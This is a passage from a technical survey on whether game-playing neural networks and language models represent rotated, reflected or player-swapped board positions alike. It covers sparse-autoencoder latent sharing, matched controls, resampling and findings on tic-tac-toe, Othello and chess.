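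Token position has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Latents that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model, and two transcripts of the same length would activate the same ones. In chess, such latents may look like board detectors, because most pieces are still on their starting squares early in the game.

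Prompt wording can affect overlap when a language model reads the board as text. Nagar and Tan found many latents that respond to markers such as "Row 1" and "empty", which appear in the description of almost any board. When they drew the board as a grid of characters instead, their starting model's clear separation of boards by player disappeared. If a pair of boards has a high sharing score in one format and a low one in the other, the shared latents probably depend on the wording.

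The number of legal moves can affect activations through the model's uncertainty. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, so its best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The entropy of that prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, depends only on the number of legal moves. Sun and colleagues found a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's output. If OthelloGPT has similar latents, any two positions with eight legal moves could share them.

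### Late layers and identical answers

Because the last layers prepare the output, two inputs that lead to the same prediction need similar vectors there, at least in the directions that determine the prediction, however the network arrived at it. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents become much more common just before the output, where some of them raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.

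The output a model has to produce can reorganise its late layers. Nagar and Tan measured how well boards separate by the player to move, using an F-statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside each group. In their trained model, it rose from 316 at layer 12 to 5,484 at layer 24. The model needs this information to answer with one of that player's numbers, so boards with the same player to move can share late latents whatever their layout.

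Rotating a board usually changes the correct answer, which should reduce the overlap in late layers. The answer stays the same when the best move is on a square that the rotation leaves in place. For example, when X opens in any corner, O's only reply that avoids a loss is the centre. So a board with a single X in the top left corner has the same correct answer after a quarter turn, and a latent that promotes the centre square would be active on both boards.

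Comparing layers helps to detect this effect. If the overlap rises only in late layers, and only for pairs with the same answer, the output is the likely explanation. Because a network sometimes makes mistakes, the controls should match both the network's answers and the correct ones.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs control for these properties directly. For each board $x$, choose a symmetric copy $gx$ that differs from $x$, and a control board $y$ from another orbit that agrees with $x$ on the suspected confounds. The quantity of interest is the within-orbit overlap minus the matched-pair overlap:

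$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[S(x, gx) - S(x, y)\big].$$

Using the same $x$ in both comparisons cancels much of the variation between boards. Suppose that $k = 32$ and that $x$ shares 20 latents with its symmetric copy, 14 with its matched control and 8 with an unrelated board. The scores are 0.45, 0.28 and 0.14. The symmetric pair's score is 0.31 higher than the unrelated pair's, but only 0.17 higher than the matched pair's.

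If $x$ and $gx$ have different correct answers, the control input $y$ should also have a different answer from $x$. If $y$ had the same answer as $x$, the control pair would have an advantage over the symmetric pair in late layers.

Matching can also be too coarse. Nagar and Tan divide games into stages of 0–3, 4–6 and 7–9 moves, so two boards at the same stage can differ by up to three marks. This may be one reason piece counts still affect their tic-tac-toe pair test.

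A positive $\Delta$ rules out only the matched properties as explanations for the overlap. Researchers can match properties in steps, starting with piece counts and then the counts in corners, on edges and in the centre. If $\Delta$ falls to zero at the second step, the shared latents probably measure those counts and do not identify the orbit. If it remains positive, a finer property is involved, such as the arrangement of marks in lines.

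Some boards with few marks have no strictly matched control. The empty board has none because it is the only orbit with no marks. There are three orbits with one mark and twelve with two. The board with X in a corner has no control with the same piece count and the same set of best moves, because an edge opening allows O several safe replies and a centre opening requires O to reply in a corner. Such boards need looser matching, and their results need to be reported separately.

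### Counting independent evidence

Leaving out boards paired with themselves matters most for boards with few marks. Applying the seven operations other than the identity to all 5,478 legal boards produces 38,346 pairs, and 642 of these pair a board with itself. That is under 2 per cent overall, but for boards with a single mark it is 15 of 63 pairs. If the other 48 pairs score 0.20 on average, including these 15 raises the average to 0.39.

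Pairs from the same orbit are also not independent. An orbit of eight boards contains 28 pairs, and each board is part of seven of them. Treating all 17,988 pairs from the 759 orbits with more than one board as separate evidence therefore makes the result look far too precise. If any two pair scores from the same orbit have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 28 scores has a variance $1 + 27 \times 0.3 = 9.1$ times as large as it would if they were independent, so the true standard error is about three times the naive one.

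The remedy is to resample whole orbits. After averaging $\Delta$ within each orbit, one draws as many orbits as there are in the data, with replacement, and recalculates the overall average. After 1,000 repetitions of the draw, the middle 95 per cent of the results give a confidence interval. Cao and colleagues resampled whole games for the same reason, since the different versions of a game share most of their moves. Control orbits should not be reused for too many boards, because reuse makes the boards' results depend on each other again.

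Choices based on the data, such as a frequency limit or a selection of promising latents, should use different orbits from the final test. Otherwise a researcher could select a latent because it is active on one board and then confirm it on that board's mirror image. When the data are game transcripts, all transformed copies of a game should go in the same part of the split.

The dataset should also contain every orientation equally often. By symmetry, each of the four possible first moves in Othello should open about a quarter of the games. In the 990,623 games that Cao and colleagues used, one first move opened only 10.78 per cent, because someone had sorted the file and cut it off at a size limit. Latent frequencies estimated from these games would be skewed towards some orientations for reasons unrelated to the model. Adding every transformed copy of each game removes the imbalance.

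### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Shuffling the orbit labels gives the values of $\Delta$ to expect if the labels are meaningless. The shuffle must exchange labels only between boards that agree on the matched properties. Otherwise it also breaks the link between the labels and piece count, which makes the null values of $\Delta$ too low. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. Nagar and Tan got this minimum for all five properties they tested this way with probes.

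With 5,478 boards, Nagar and Tan found that every F-statistic in their main comparison was significant at $p < 10^{-68}$, including values for symmetry class that they describe as noise. They therefore relied on the relative sizes of the effects rather than on p-values.

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and input tokens. It has learned nothing about the game, so any overlap in its latents comes from the input and the architecture. This baseline needs its own autoencoder, which Karvonen and colleagues trained on the activations of an Othello model with random weights. Reconstructing the board from its latents gave a score of 0.08, compared with 0.95 for the trained model. When they instead chose the single latent that best detected each square's state, the average score was 0.27 for the random model and 0.52 for the trained one, so even the random model's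 latents partly matched the board.

In language models, the difference between trained and random networks can be much smaller. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how accurately written explanations of latents predict where the latents activate. In many cases the scores were similar for trained and random models. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes a random network a good test for overlap due to shared prompt words. These latents also did not become more varied in later layers, as the trained models' latents did. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did, so they are a stricter baseline.

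Overlap can also arise because two activation vectors are nearly the same, which gives them similar top latents in almost any dictionary, whether or not its latents mean anything. If a dictionary of random directions gives the same $\Delta$ as a trained one, the result is about the similarity of the vectors and not about particular latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or decoder kept, or stayed close to, its random starting values. The ordinary ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at predicting a property from one latent in only 21, and at changing the model's output as intended in only 20.

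### How the dictionary changes the result

The same network can produce different sharing scores with different autoencoders. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 halves the minimum chance overlap at $k = 32$, from 0.25 to 0.125. A wider dictionary can also divide a general latent into several specific ones (feature splitting). For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for a mark in any corner, while a larger one has a separate latent for each corner. A corner board and its quarter turn would then share the latent in the small dictionary but not in the larger one.

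Absorption can hide a shared latent in a less regular way. Suppose one direction represents "a mark in any corner" and a perpendicular one represents "a mark in the top left corner", which can only be present if the first is. If each direction has its own latent, both latents are active on a board with a mark in the top left corner, and their activations sum to 2 when each direction has strength 1. A single specialised latent that writes both directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty for hierarchical features. The general latent stays off when the mark is in the top left corner but remains active for the other three corners. The sharing score therefore drops, even though the network represents "a mark in any corner" the same way on all four boards.

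Too much sparsity can also mix correlated features into the same latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with five known features, allowing an average of 1.8 active latents when the data had 2.0 active features. When one feature was correlated with the others, the latents for the other four absorbed part of its direction. This did not happen when the features were uncorrelated. In Othello, corners are more likely to be occupied late in the game, so an autoencoder that is too sparse could mix move number, a confound, into its corner latents.

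Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder, each with 8,192 latents, on activations from the sixth layer of OthelloGPT. With default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. If all active latents count as top latents, the overlap expected by chance would be at least about 0.13 latents for the sparsest autoencoder and 399 for the densest.

To make the comparison fairer, Cao and colleagues averaged the number of active latents in the best-scoring version of each type, which gave a target of 219. They then chose the version of each type closest to that target. The selected autoencoders had between 184 and 260 active latents. Chance overlap grows with the square of this number, so the minimum chance overlap still doubles across that range, from about 4.1 to 8.3 latents.

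Autoencoders with similar sparsity differed in how much of the board they captured. Cao and colleagues labelled each latent with the square states that it predicts with at least 95 per cent precision, then rebuilt boards from the labels of the active latents. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. They built the comparison to detect illegal moves, not to study symmetry, but it affects how to interpret a low sharing score. In a dictionary with an F1 score near 0.464, symmetric boards may fail to share latents because the dictionary captures little of the board. Five of the autoencoders used raw activations and three used standardised ones, so their activation sizes are not directly comparable.

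Overlap also depends on the autoencoders' training data. Nagar and Tan trained theirs on general web text because earlier research had found that a narrow dataset can produce neat latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model. But a general dictionary may have few latents for board patterns. Symmetric boards would then share mostly latents for ordinary words, giving a high sharing score but a $\Delta$ near zero.

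Even the random starting values can change which latents an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a smaller model, GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

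On average, the unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44 per cent. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. A score that gives rare latents more weight therefore also favours the least reproducible ones. Together, though, the unstable latents covered similar subspaces in each run, so they were not pure noise. Two runs can divide the same information among different latents, so $\Delta$ should be calculated separately for several runs and then compared.

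Choosing the autoencoder with the best benchmark score does not solve the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the tests in *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection for language models. One test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents linked to one category and checks whether the probe for that category loses more accuracy than the others. When the test removed 500 latents, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. *SAEBench* also reports higher scores on this test for a random model than for a trained one, but notes that the probes' different starting accuracies may make the comparison misleading.

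Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs with three random seeds each. On nine of the scores, a different design ranked first for each seed. The rankings for some tests also changed with the number of latents removed, which is a reason to report $\Delta$ for several values of $k$.

Chanin's rule for judging whether a difference is reliable also applies to $\Delta$. With noise estimated from five repeated measurements, two single scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations to be distinguishable at the 95 per cent level. So if $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.02 across five training runs, a difference in $\Delta$ of less than about 0.08 between two autoencoder designs, each trained once, could be due to the seed.

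## Do models represent rotated and reflected boards alike?

Researchers can expect a network to treat two boards alike only if the boards are equivalent under the game's rules. In tic-tac-toe, a quarter turn of any legal board gives another legal board. In Othello, a quarter turn makes the opening moves illegal, and in chess it would make pawns move sideways. A test of symmetry therefore has to start from the rotations and reflections that preserve each game's rules.

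### The symmetries of three games

The layout of a tic-tac-toe board matters to the rules only because it determines the eight winning lines. Corners lie on three lines, edge squares on two and the centre on four, so a rearrangement that preserves the lines must send corners to corners. It must also keep opposite corners opposite, because they share a line through the centre. Only the eight operations of D4 meet both conditions, so D4 is the full symmetry group of the board.

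Othello has fewer symmetries. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. This rule works the same way in every orientation, but the starting position does not. White's two discs start at the top left and bottom right of the four centre squares, Black's start on the other two, and Black moves first. With columns lettered from the left and rows numbered from the top, Black has four legal openings:

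| Operation | D3 becomes | C4 becomes | F5 becomes | E6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half turn | E6 | F5 | C4 | D3 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A1–H8 | C4 | D3 | E6 | F5 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A8–H1 | F5 | E6 | D3 | C4 |
| Clockwise quarter turn | F4 | E3 | D6 | C5 |

The first three operations only permute the four openings. The quarter turn sends each of them to a square where Black can't play. F4, for example, touches a white disc, but there is no black disc beyond it, so the move traps nothing. The other quarter turn and the reflections across the vertical and horizontal axes also send the openings to squares where Black can't play, because all four operations swap the colours of the starting discs.

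Othello's group therefore has four members, including the identity. Each of the other three moves every possible first move to a different square, so every game has exactly four distinct versions. A transcript rotated by 90 degrees begins with an illegal move, so a training set of legal games contains nothing like it. If such a transcript activates different latents from the original, that is not evidence against a code for Othello's symmetries.

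In chess, pawns advance towards the opponent's side, so rotating the board or reflecting it top to bottom reverses their direction or turns it sideways. A left-right reflection keeps their direction but moves the king from the e-file to the d-file, where the rules don't allow castling. If a position has pawns, only the left-right reflection can preserve the rules, and only after both players have lost the right to castle. Without pawns or castling rights, all eight operations in D4 preserve the rules.

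### Training language models on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan looked for symmetry in three small language models: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on correct moves, but the models just repeated the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes some reasoning and a move, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. The reward weighted legality, correctness and the required format equally.

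Reinforcement learning raised the larger Qwen model's rate of best moves from 8.0 to 75.6 per cent. The smaller Qwen model reached 42.1 per cent and Llama 27.3 per cent. Most of the symmetry analysis concerns the larger Qwen model.

The experiment divided the boards in two ways. The first was a random split, with 4,382 boards for training, 549 for testing and the rest for validation. Every test board had at least one symmetric copy in the training set. If a test board's orbit contains eight boards, the chance that none of the other seven is in an 80 per cent training sample is $0.2^7$, or about 1 in 78,000. The second split kept each orbit within a single set, with 3,825 boards for training and 823 for testing.

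If the model transferred answers from a board to its rotated copies, held-out boards should benefit from the random split. Nagar and Tan found little sign of this:

| Split | Best moves on training boards | Best moves on held-out boards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| Whole orbits | 72.9% | 71.9% |

Held-out accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the random split, but training accuracy was also 5.8 points higher. The gap therefore reflects a difference between the two training runs, and copies in the training set gave no visible advantage. But a model that had learned a general method for choosing moves would show the same pattern whether or not the method used symmetry, so the comparison shows only that the model did not simply memorise boards.

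### Symmetry class in the activations

Nagar and Tan applied their autoencoders, trained on general web text, to the activations at the last token of each prompt. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from selected groups, and plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE. t-SNE tends to keep similar vectors close together, but it distorts larger distances, and its axes have no fixed meaning. They then measured how well different labels separated the boards along the main axis.

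The table gives their F-statistics for layer 12 and the share of the variation that each label explains. The shares are calculated here from the F-statistics, assuming that the symmetry test used all 765 orbits as labels.

| Label | Classes | F before training | F after training | Share explained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | 2 | 5,285 | 316 | 5% |
| Stage of the game | 3 | 274 | 2,330 | 46% |
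| Symmetry class | 765 | 26 | 12 | 66% |

Nagar and Tan treat the low values for symmetry class as noise. However, F-statistics for labels with such different numbers of classes aren't directly comparable, because the calculation divides the variation between classes by the number of classes minus one. With $K$ classes and $N$ boards, the share of the variation that a label explains is

$$\frac{F(K-1)}{F(K-1) + N - K}.$$

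For symmetry class, $F = 12$, $K = 765$ and $N = 5{,}478$, which gives a share of variance of 0.66. A small $F$ can therefore occur with a large share of variance.

Much of the 66 per cent comes from confounds, so this result does not show that the model encodes orbits. All boards in an orbit have the same number of marks and therefore belong to the same stage, so the orbit labels must explain at least the 46 per cent that the stage explains. Randomly dividing each stage into as many classes as it has orbits would add about 8 points. The remaining 12 points could come from the exact number of marks, which the three stages don't record, or from a property more closely tied to the orbit.

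Results are similar with adjusted mutual information, which measures how well the clusters match the labels after correcting for chance (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). For symmetry class, it fell from 0.13 before training to 0.07 after. The trained model's values were also 0.07 for the player to move and 0.22 for the stage. The results suggest that training did not strengthen any grouping by symmetry, but they don't show that the grouping was absent.

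Smaller clusters give more specific evidence. Many contain boards with the same pattern in a particular row, column or diagonal, such as late boards with exactly one empty square in the top row. A quarter turn would move that pattern to the right-hand column, and the board would no longer fit the cluster's description. Only 4 of 792 clusters showed signs of grouping symmetric boards. All four contained late positions, and Nagar and Tan attribute the grouping to the stage of the game.

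None of these tests compares the top latents of a board with those of its rotated copy. The autoencoders served as a filter before the projection onto a plane, and that projection could hide heavy overlap between the sets of latents active on symmetric boards. The general dictionary may also lack latents for board patterns. The activations come from 11 of the 28 layers and only from the last prompt token, so the tests would miss a code for symmetry at the tokens that describe the board.

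### The pair test

The pair test mentioned earlier used the raw activations, without an autoencoder. Nagar and Tan report an AUC of 0.70 in the middle layer, both before and after training. The AUC here is the probability that a symmetric pair is more similar than a control pair from the same stage of the game.

The controls are loose enough to explain a score of this size. The middle stage, with four to six marks, contains 3,536 of the 5,478 legal boards: 756 with four marks, 1,260 with five and 1,520 with six. Symmetric boards always have the same number of marks and the same player to move, but two boards drawn at random from this stage match in number of marks only 36 per cent of the time and in player to move 54 per cent of the time.

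If a similarity measure depended only on which player is to move, a symmetric pair would score higher than the 46 per cent of controls that differ in the player to move and tie with the other 54 per cent. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$. A representation with no information about the layout of the board could therefore exceed the 0.70 observed in this stage.

The test can also miss symmetry that the model does represent. Similarity between whole vectors depends most on the directions with the largest variation, so a few invariant directions might hardly affect it. Comparing individual latents would reduce this problem, and controls with the same number of marks for each player would remove the confound from mark counts.

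The lack of change during training is more informative. The model improved greatly at the game, but its representations of symmetric boards became no more similar relative to the controls. Nagar and Tan point out that transformers have no built-in equivariance under D4, and that the reward depended only on the model's answer. Nothing in the training specifically encouraged a symmetric representation.

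### Corresponding moves on symmetric boards

A model's moves offer another test. As the example of X opening in the centre showed, a policy that always picks one definite move can't always be equivariant. Let $\pi(x)$ be the move it picks on board $x$. Equivariance requires

$$\pi(gx) = g\,\pi(x).$$

If $g$ is in the stabiliser of $x$, then $gx = x$ and the equation becomes $\pi(x) = g\,\pi(x)$. So every operation that leaves the board unchanged must also leave the chosen square in place.

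When X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre and O moves next, a half turn leaves the board unchanged. The half turn keeps only the occupied centre in place, so no legal move meets the condition. The four edge squares are equally good, and the stabiliser can map any one of them to any other. A deterministic policy that picks one of them therefore breaks the symmetry.

Of the 5,478 legal boards, 582 have some symmetry of their own, but not all of them cause this problem. When X has opened in a corner, the only operation besides the identity that preserves the board is reflection in the diagonal through that corner. O's best reply, the centre, lies on this diagonal, so the reflection leaves it in place.

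The conflict disappears when a board has a unique best move. An operation that leaves the board unchanged can only map best moves to best moves, so a single best move must stay where it is. Nagar and Tan therefore give an exact ceiling of 100 per cent for pairs in which each board has a unique best move. When several moves are tied for best, even a perfect player could choose different ones on two copies of a board.

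As reported earlier, the larger Qwen model chose corresponding moves for 56.7 per cent of pairs from trained orbits and 57.7 per cent of pairs from unseen ones. Among pairs with unique best moves, the rates were 60.0 and 62.7 per cent. These figures imply a rate of about 52 per cent in both groups for pairs without unique best moves. Training on an orbit made no measurable difference, and the model fell far short of the ceiling.

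Even so, its choices on symmetric boards were not independent. The version trained on the random split found the best move on 62.1 per cent of boards with a unique best move. If success on one board were independent of success on its copy, both choices would be correct in about 39 per cent of pairs and both wrong in about 14 per cent. The choices would then correspond in at most 53 per cent of pairs, even if every pair of wrong moves corresponded. They actually corresponded in 60.5 per cent.

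Shared difficulty could explain the excess. Symmetric boards have the same threats and the same number of legal moves, so a position that is easy in one orientation tends to be easy in the others. The model could also be using symmetry only partially, for example with some latents invariant and others tied to fixed squares. Nagar and Tan tested samples of roughly 2,100 pairs, a small share of the 17,988 pairs among legal boards, although that total includes finished games.

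### Where patching changes the move

To find where the model selects a move, Nagar and Tan ran activation patching on 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair had the same player to move and differed only in the position of one of the opponent's marks. Each board had a unique best move, and the best moves differed between the two boards. Nagar and Tan replaced one board's activations with the other's only at the answer position.

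Without patching, the model played the receiver's best move on 72 of the 100 pairs and the donor's best move on 10. After patching at layer 25, it played the donor's best move on 66 pairs. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change its behaviour. When the donor was a random, unrelated board, the model played the donor's move in only 12 of 100 cases.

This last control shows that inserting activations from another prompt isn't enough to redirect the answer. But if the vector at layer 25 simply contained the chosen move, an unrelated donor should transfer its move too. The low transfer rate suggests that the answer also depends on how well the donor's vector fits the rest of the receiver's prompt.

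The experiment changed activations only at the answer position, so later layers could still read the original board from the other tokens. This may explain why intervening at earlier layers left behaviour unchanged. Board information may therefore be present and important at layer 13 without this experiment detecting it.

A related experiment added a direction that separates boards with X to move from boards with O to move. This never switched the model's answer from one player's move numbers to the other's at any of six layers, although random directions of the same size disrupted the output when they were large enough. The direction therefore does not determine the answer by itself.

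Neither intervention tests symmetry directly. The paired boards differ by one moved mark, and the patching would work just as well in a model that did not encode orbits. The patching does show that the vector at the answer position decides the move only near the end of the network, whatever the model does with symmetry in its middle layers.

### Rotating chess positions

Rotating a chess board changes a position's moves but not its value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this to test six large language models: GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 Turbo, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to evaluate 500 positions, and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

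Hu and colleagues made random legal moves from the starting position, removed all the pawns, and rotated the board by a half turn, keeping the colours of the pieces and the player to move the same. They evaluated both versions of each position with the chess engine Stockfish and kept only pairs whose evaluations differed by at most 80 centipawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one lost, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent.

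All six models failed, and even the most consistent gave evaluations within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other on only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often classified the rotated positions as illegal, although all were legal. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs received two ordinary scores, so an average over those pairs alone would hide most of the failures.

A model that computed a position's value from its orbit would give both versions the same score. The results therefore rule out such a computation for most of these positions. They don't rule out invariant latents elsewhere in the models, because the test covers only the output. A half turn also puts White's pieces on the side of the board where Black usually starts. Such positions are probably rare in training text, so the models may have failed because the notation looked unusual.

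Hu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which two conventional engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (which is built around a neural network), also changed their evaluations when positions were rotated or reflected. Other tests found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Inconsistent scores from an engine that searches can therefore result from limited search as well as from a representation that depends on the board's orientation.

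### Othello variants and relabelled squares

In Othello, behaviour reveals less about how a model represents symmetry. The ideal prediction for random games gives every legal move equal probability, which is equivariant under the game's four symmetries. Any model that learns this task well must therefore have almost equivariant outputs, even if it processes each symmetric version of a game separately. Determining whether it does requires comparing its activations across those versions.

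In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) compared different games in this way. They trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and its variants. Two variants change the rules. NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost trapped discs, while DelFlank removes trapped discs and uses different conditions for legal moves. A third variant, Iago, keeps all the rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

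Iago therefore relabels the squares of ordinary Othello, but the relabelling is not a rotation or reflection. Neighbouring squares can have tokens that ordinarily stand for squares at opposite ends of the board. A model trained on both games has to learn from the transcripts that they have the same geometry.

Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to read the state of every square and compared the probes' directions between games. Each game has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The table gives their average cosine similarity before and after a rotation, fitted separately in each layer, that aligns the two sets as closely as possible.

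| Comparison with ordinary Othello | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Up to about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

As the last row shows, a rotation fitted in 512 dimensions can bring even random sets of directions into considerable agreement. The 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68, not zero.

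A second test provides stronger evidence because it uses games that were not used to fit the rotation. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to activations from matching pairs of games, pooled across all layers. They then gave the model new games of ordinary Othello and applied the rotation at one layer. The model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly at every layer except the last. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than spreading the probability evenly over all moves. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9.

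This is the relation $h(gx) = R(g)\,h(x)$ from the discussion of invariant latents, with the scrambling of tokens as $g$ and the fitted rotation as $R(g)$. Equivalent representations need not share latents. The direction for a square's state in ordinary Othello is almost perpendicular to the matching direction in Iago, so a sparse autoencoder would probably use separate latents for the two. The sharing score could then be close to chance even though a single rotation relates the two representations.

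None of the variants rotates or reflects the board, so the experiment doesn't show whether OthelloGPT represents a game and its half-turned version alike. Researchers could test this with the same procedure by pairing each transcript with its half-turned version, fitting one matrix to the activations, and checking it on new games. If the matrix left some directions almost unchanged, latents with those encoder directions would be invariant under the half turn. If it moved nearly all the directions, the model would have an equivariant representation with few shared latents. Each of the two diagonal reflections would need its own matrix, and the product of the two should be close to the half-turn matrix.

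### Chess latents for patterns and squares

Among the latents that Karvonen and colleagues found in a chess model, one detects a knight on f3 and another detects pins anywhere on the board. Two more recent dictionaries also contain both square-specific and board-wide latents. Both use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but take the input of one part of a layer and reconstruct that part's output from a few active latents.

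In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. They labelled the first 20 latents from each of two layers, using the positions that activated each latent most strongly. Some labels describe a relation between pieces that can occur in many places on the board, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop or a square from which a knight can give check. Others refer to particular squares, such as the label for a latent that responds to a weakened b3, b6, f3 or f6 in the opening.

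The squares in this last example don't form a symmetric set. A left-right reflection moves b3 to g3 and f3 to c3, but neither g3 nor c3 is on the list. If the label is right, the latent would not respond to the reflected pattern. This is unsurprising in the opening, when the two sides of the board are usually not equivalent because of castling.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed a Leela Chess Zero network into transcoder latents and similar units for its attention layers, which move information between squares. To check their labels, they wrote an explicit rule for when each selected latent or unit should be active and compared it with the actual activations. Precision is the share of activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the latent or unit.

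| Pattern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square from which the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under one's own king | 100% | 8.6% |

For symmetry, recall matters more than precision, because a latent with high precision and low recall may detect a pattern only in one part of the board or in one orientation. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the low recall to feature splitting. Features could split by orientation, but they could equally split by the pieces involved or the stage of the game.

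The knight latent responds to knights on any square, but it is in the network's first layer, where the input already encodes which piece is on each square. The latent for capturable pieces is stronger evidence of a general pattern because it is in the seventh layer and has to combine information about at least two squares.

These networks also differ from OthelloGPT in that each square has its own token and activation vector, and the same latents are available at every square. Reflecting a position without castling rights left to right moves a knight on b3 to g3, and the same knight latent becomes active at g3 instead of b3. The location of the latent's activity gives the pose.

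The sharing score then depends on how researchers collect the top latents. If they pool them over the whole board, the knight latent is active in both the original and reflected positions. If they compare b3 with b3, the latent is active there in only one of the two positions. They can also compare each square with its mirror image, which tests directly whether the latents follow the reflection. Pooling also makes piece count a stronger confound, because any two positions with an enemy knight share this latent, wherever their other pieces are.

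## Why do player-swapped positions share latents?

The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. Unlike a rotation, this player swap leaves every disc where it is. It also has the clearest evidence of a relative frame of any of the symmetries. OthelloGPT represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and hardly at all as black or white.

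### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that hold discs at the start of the game. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

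Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong. The error was 26.7 to 28.9 per cent when the network had random weights, so training had made the colours only a little easier for linear probes to read. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

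Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. A disc counted as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and as "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Nanda had first described the idea in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, after about 20 hours of work. With the new labels, linear probes were almost perfect:

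| Labels | Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Guess each square's most common state at that move | 61.8% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello models in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and got nearly the same result. Their best accuracies were 75.8 per cent for the colours and 99.5 per cent for "mine" and "yours".

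The linear probe's accuracy of 75 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because empty squares are easy to classify. On average, 30 of the 64 squares (47 per cent) are empty over the positions after moves 1 to 59 of a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be about 73 per cent accurate. So if the linear probe identified every empty square, it classified the colour correctly for only about 53 per cent of the discs.

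### Why one labelling is linear and the other is not

Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The relative label is their product:

$$r = c\,p,$$

which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". In terms of yes-or-no values, this is an exclusive-or: the answer depends on whether the two inputs match, and neither input predicts it alone. Since $p^2 = 1$, the colour is also a product, $c = r\,p$.

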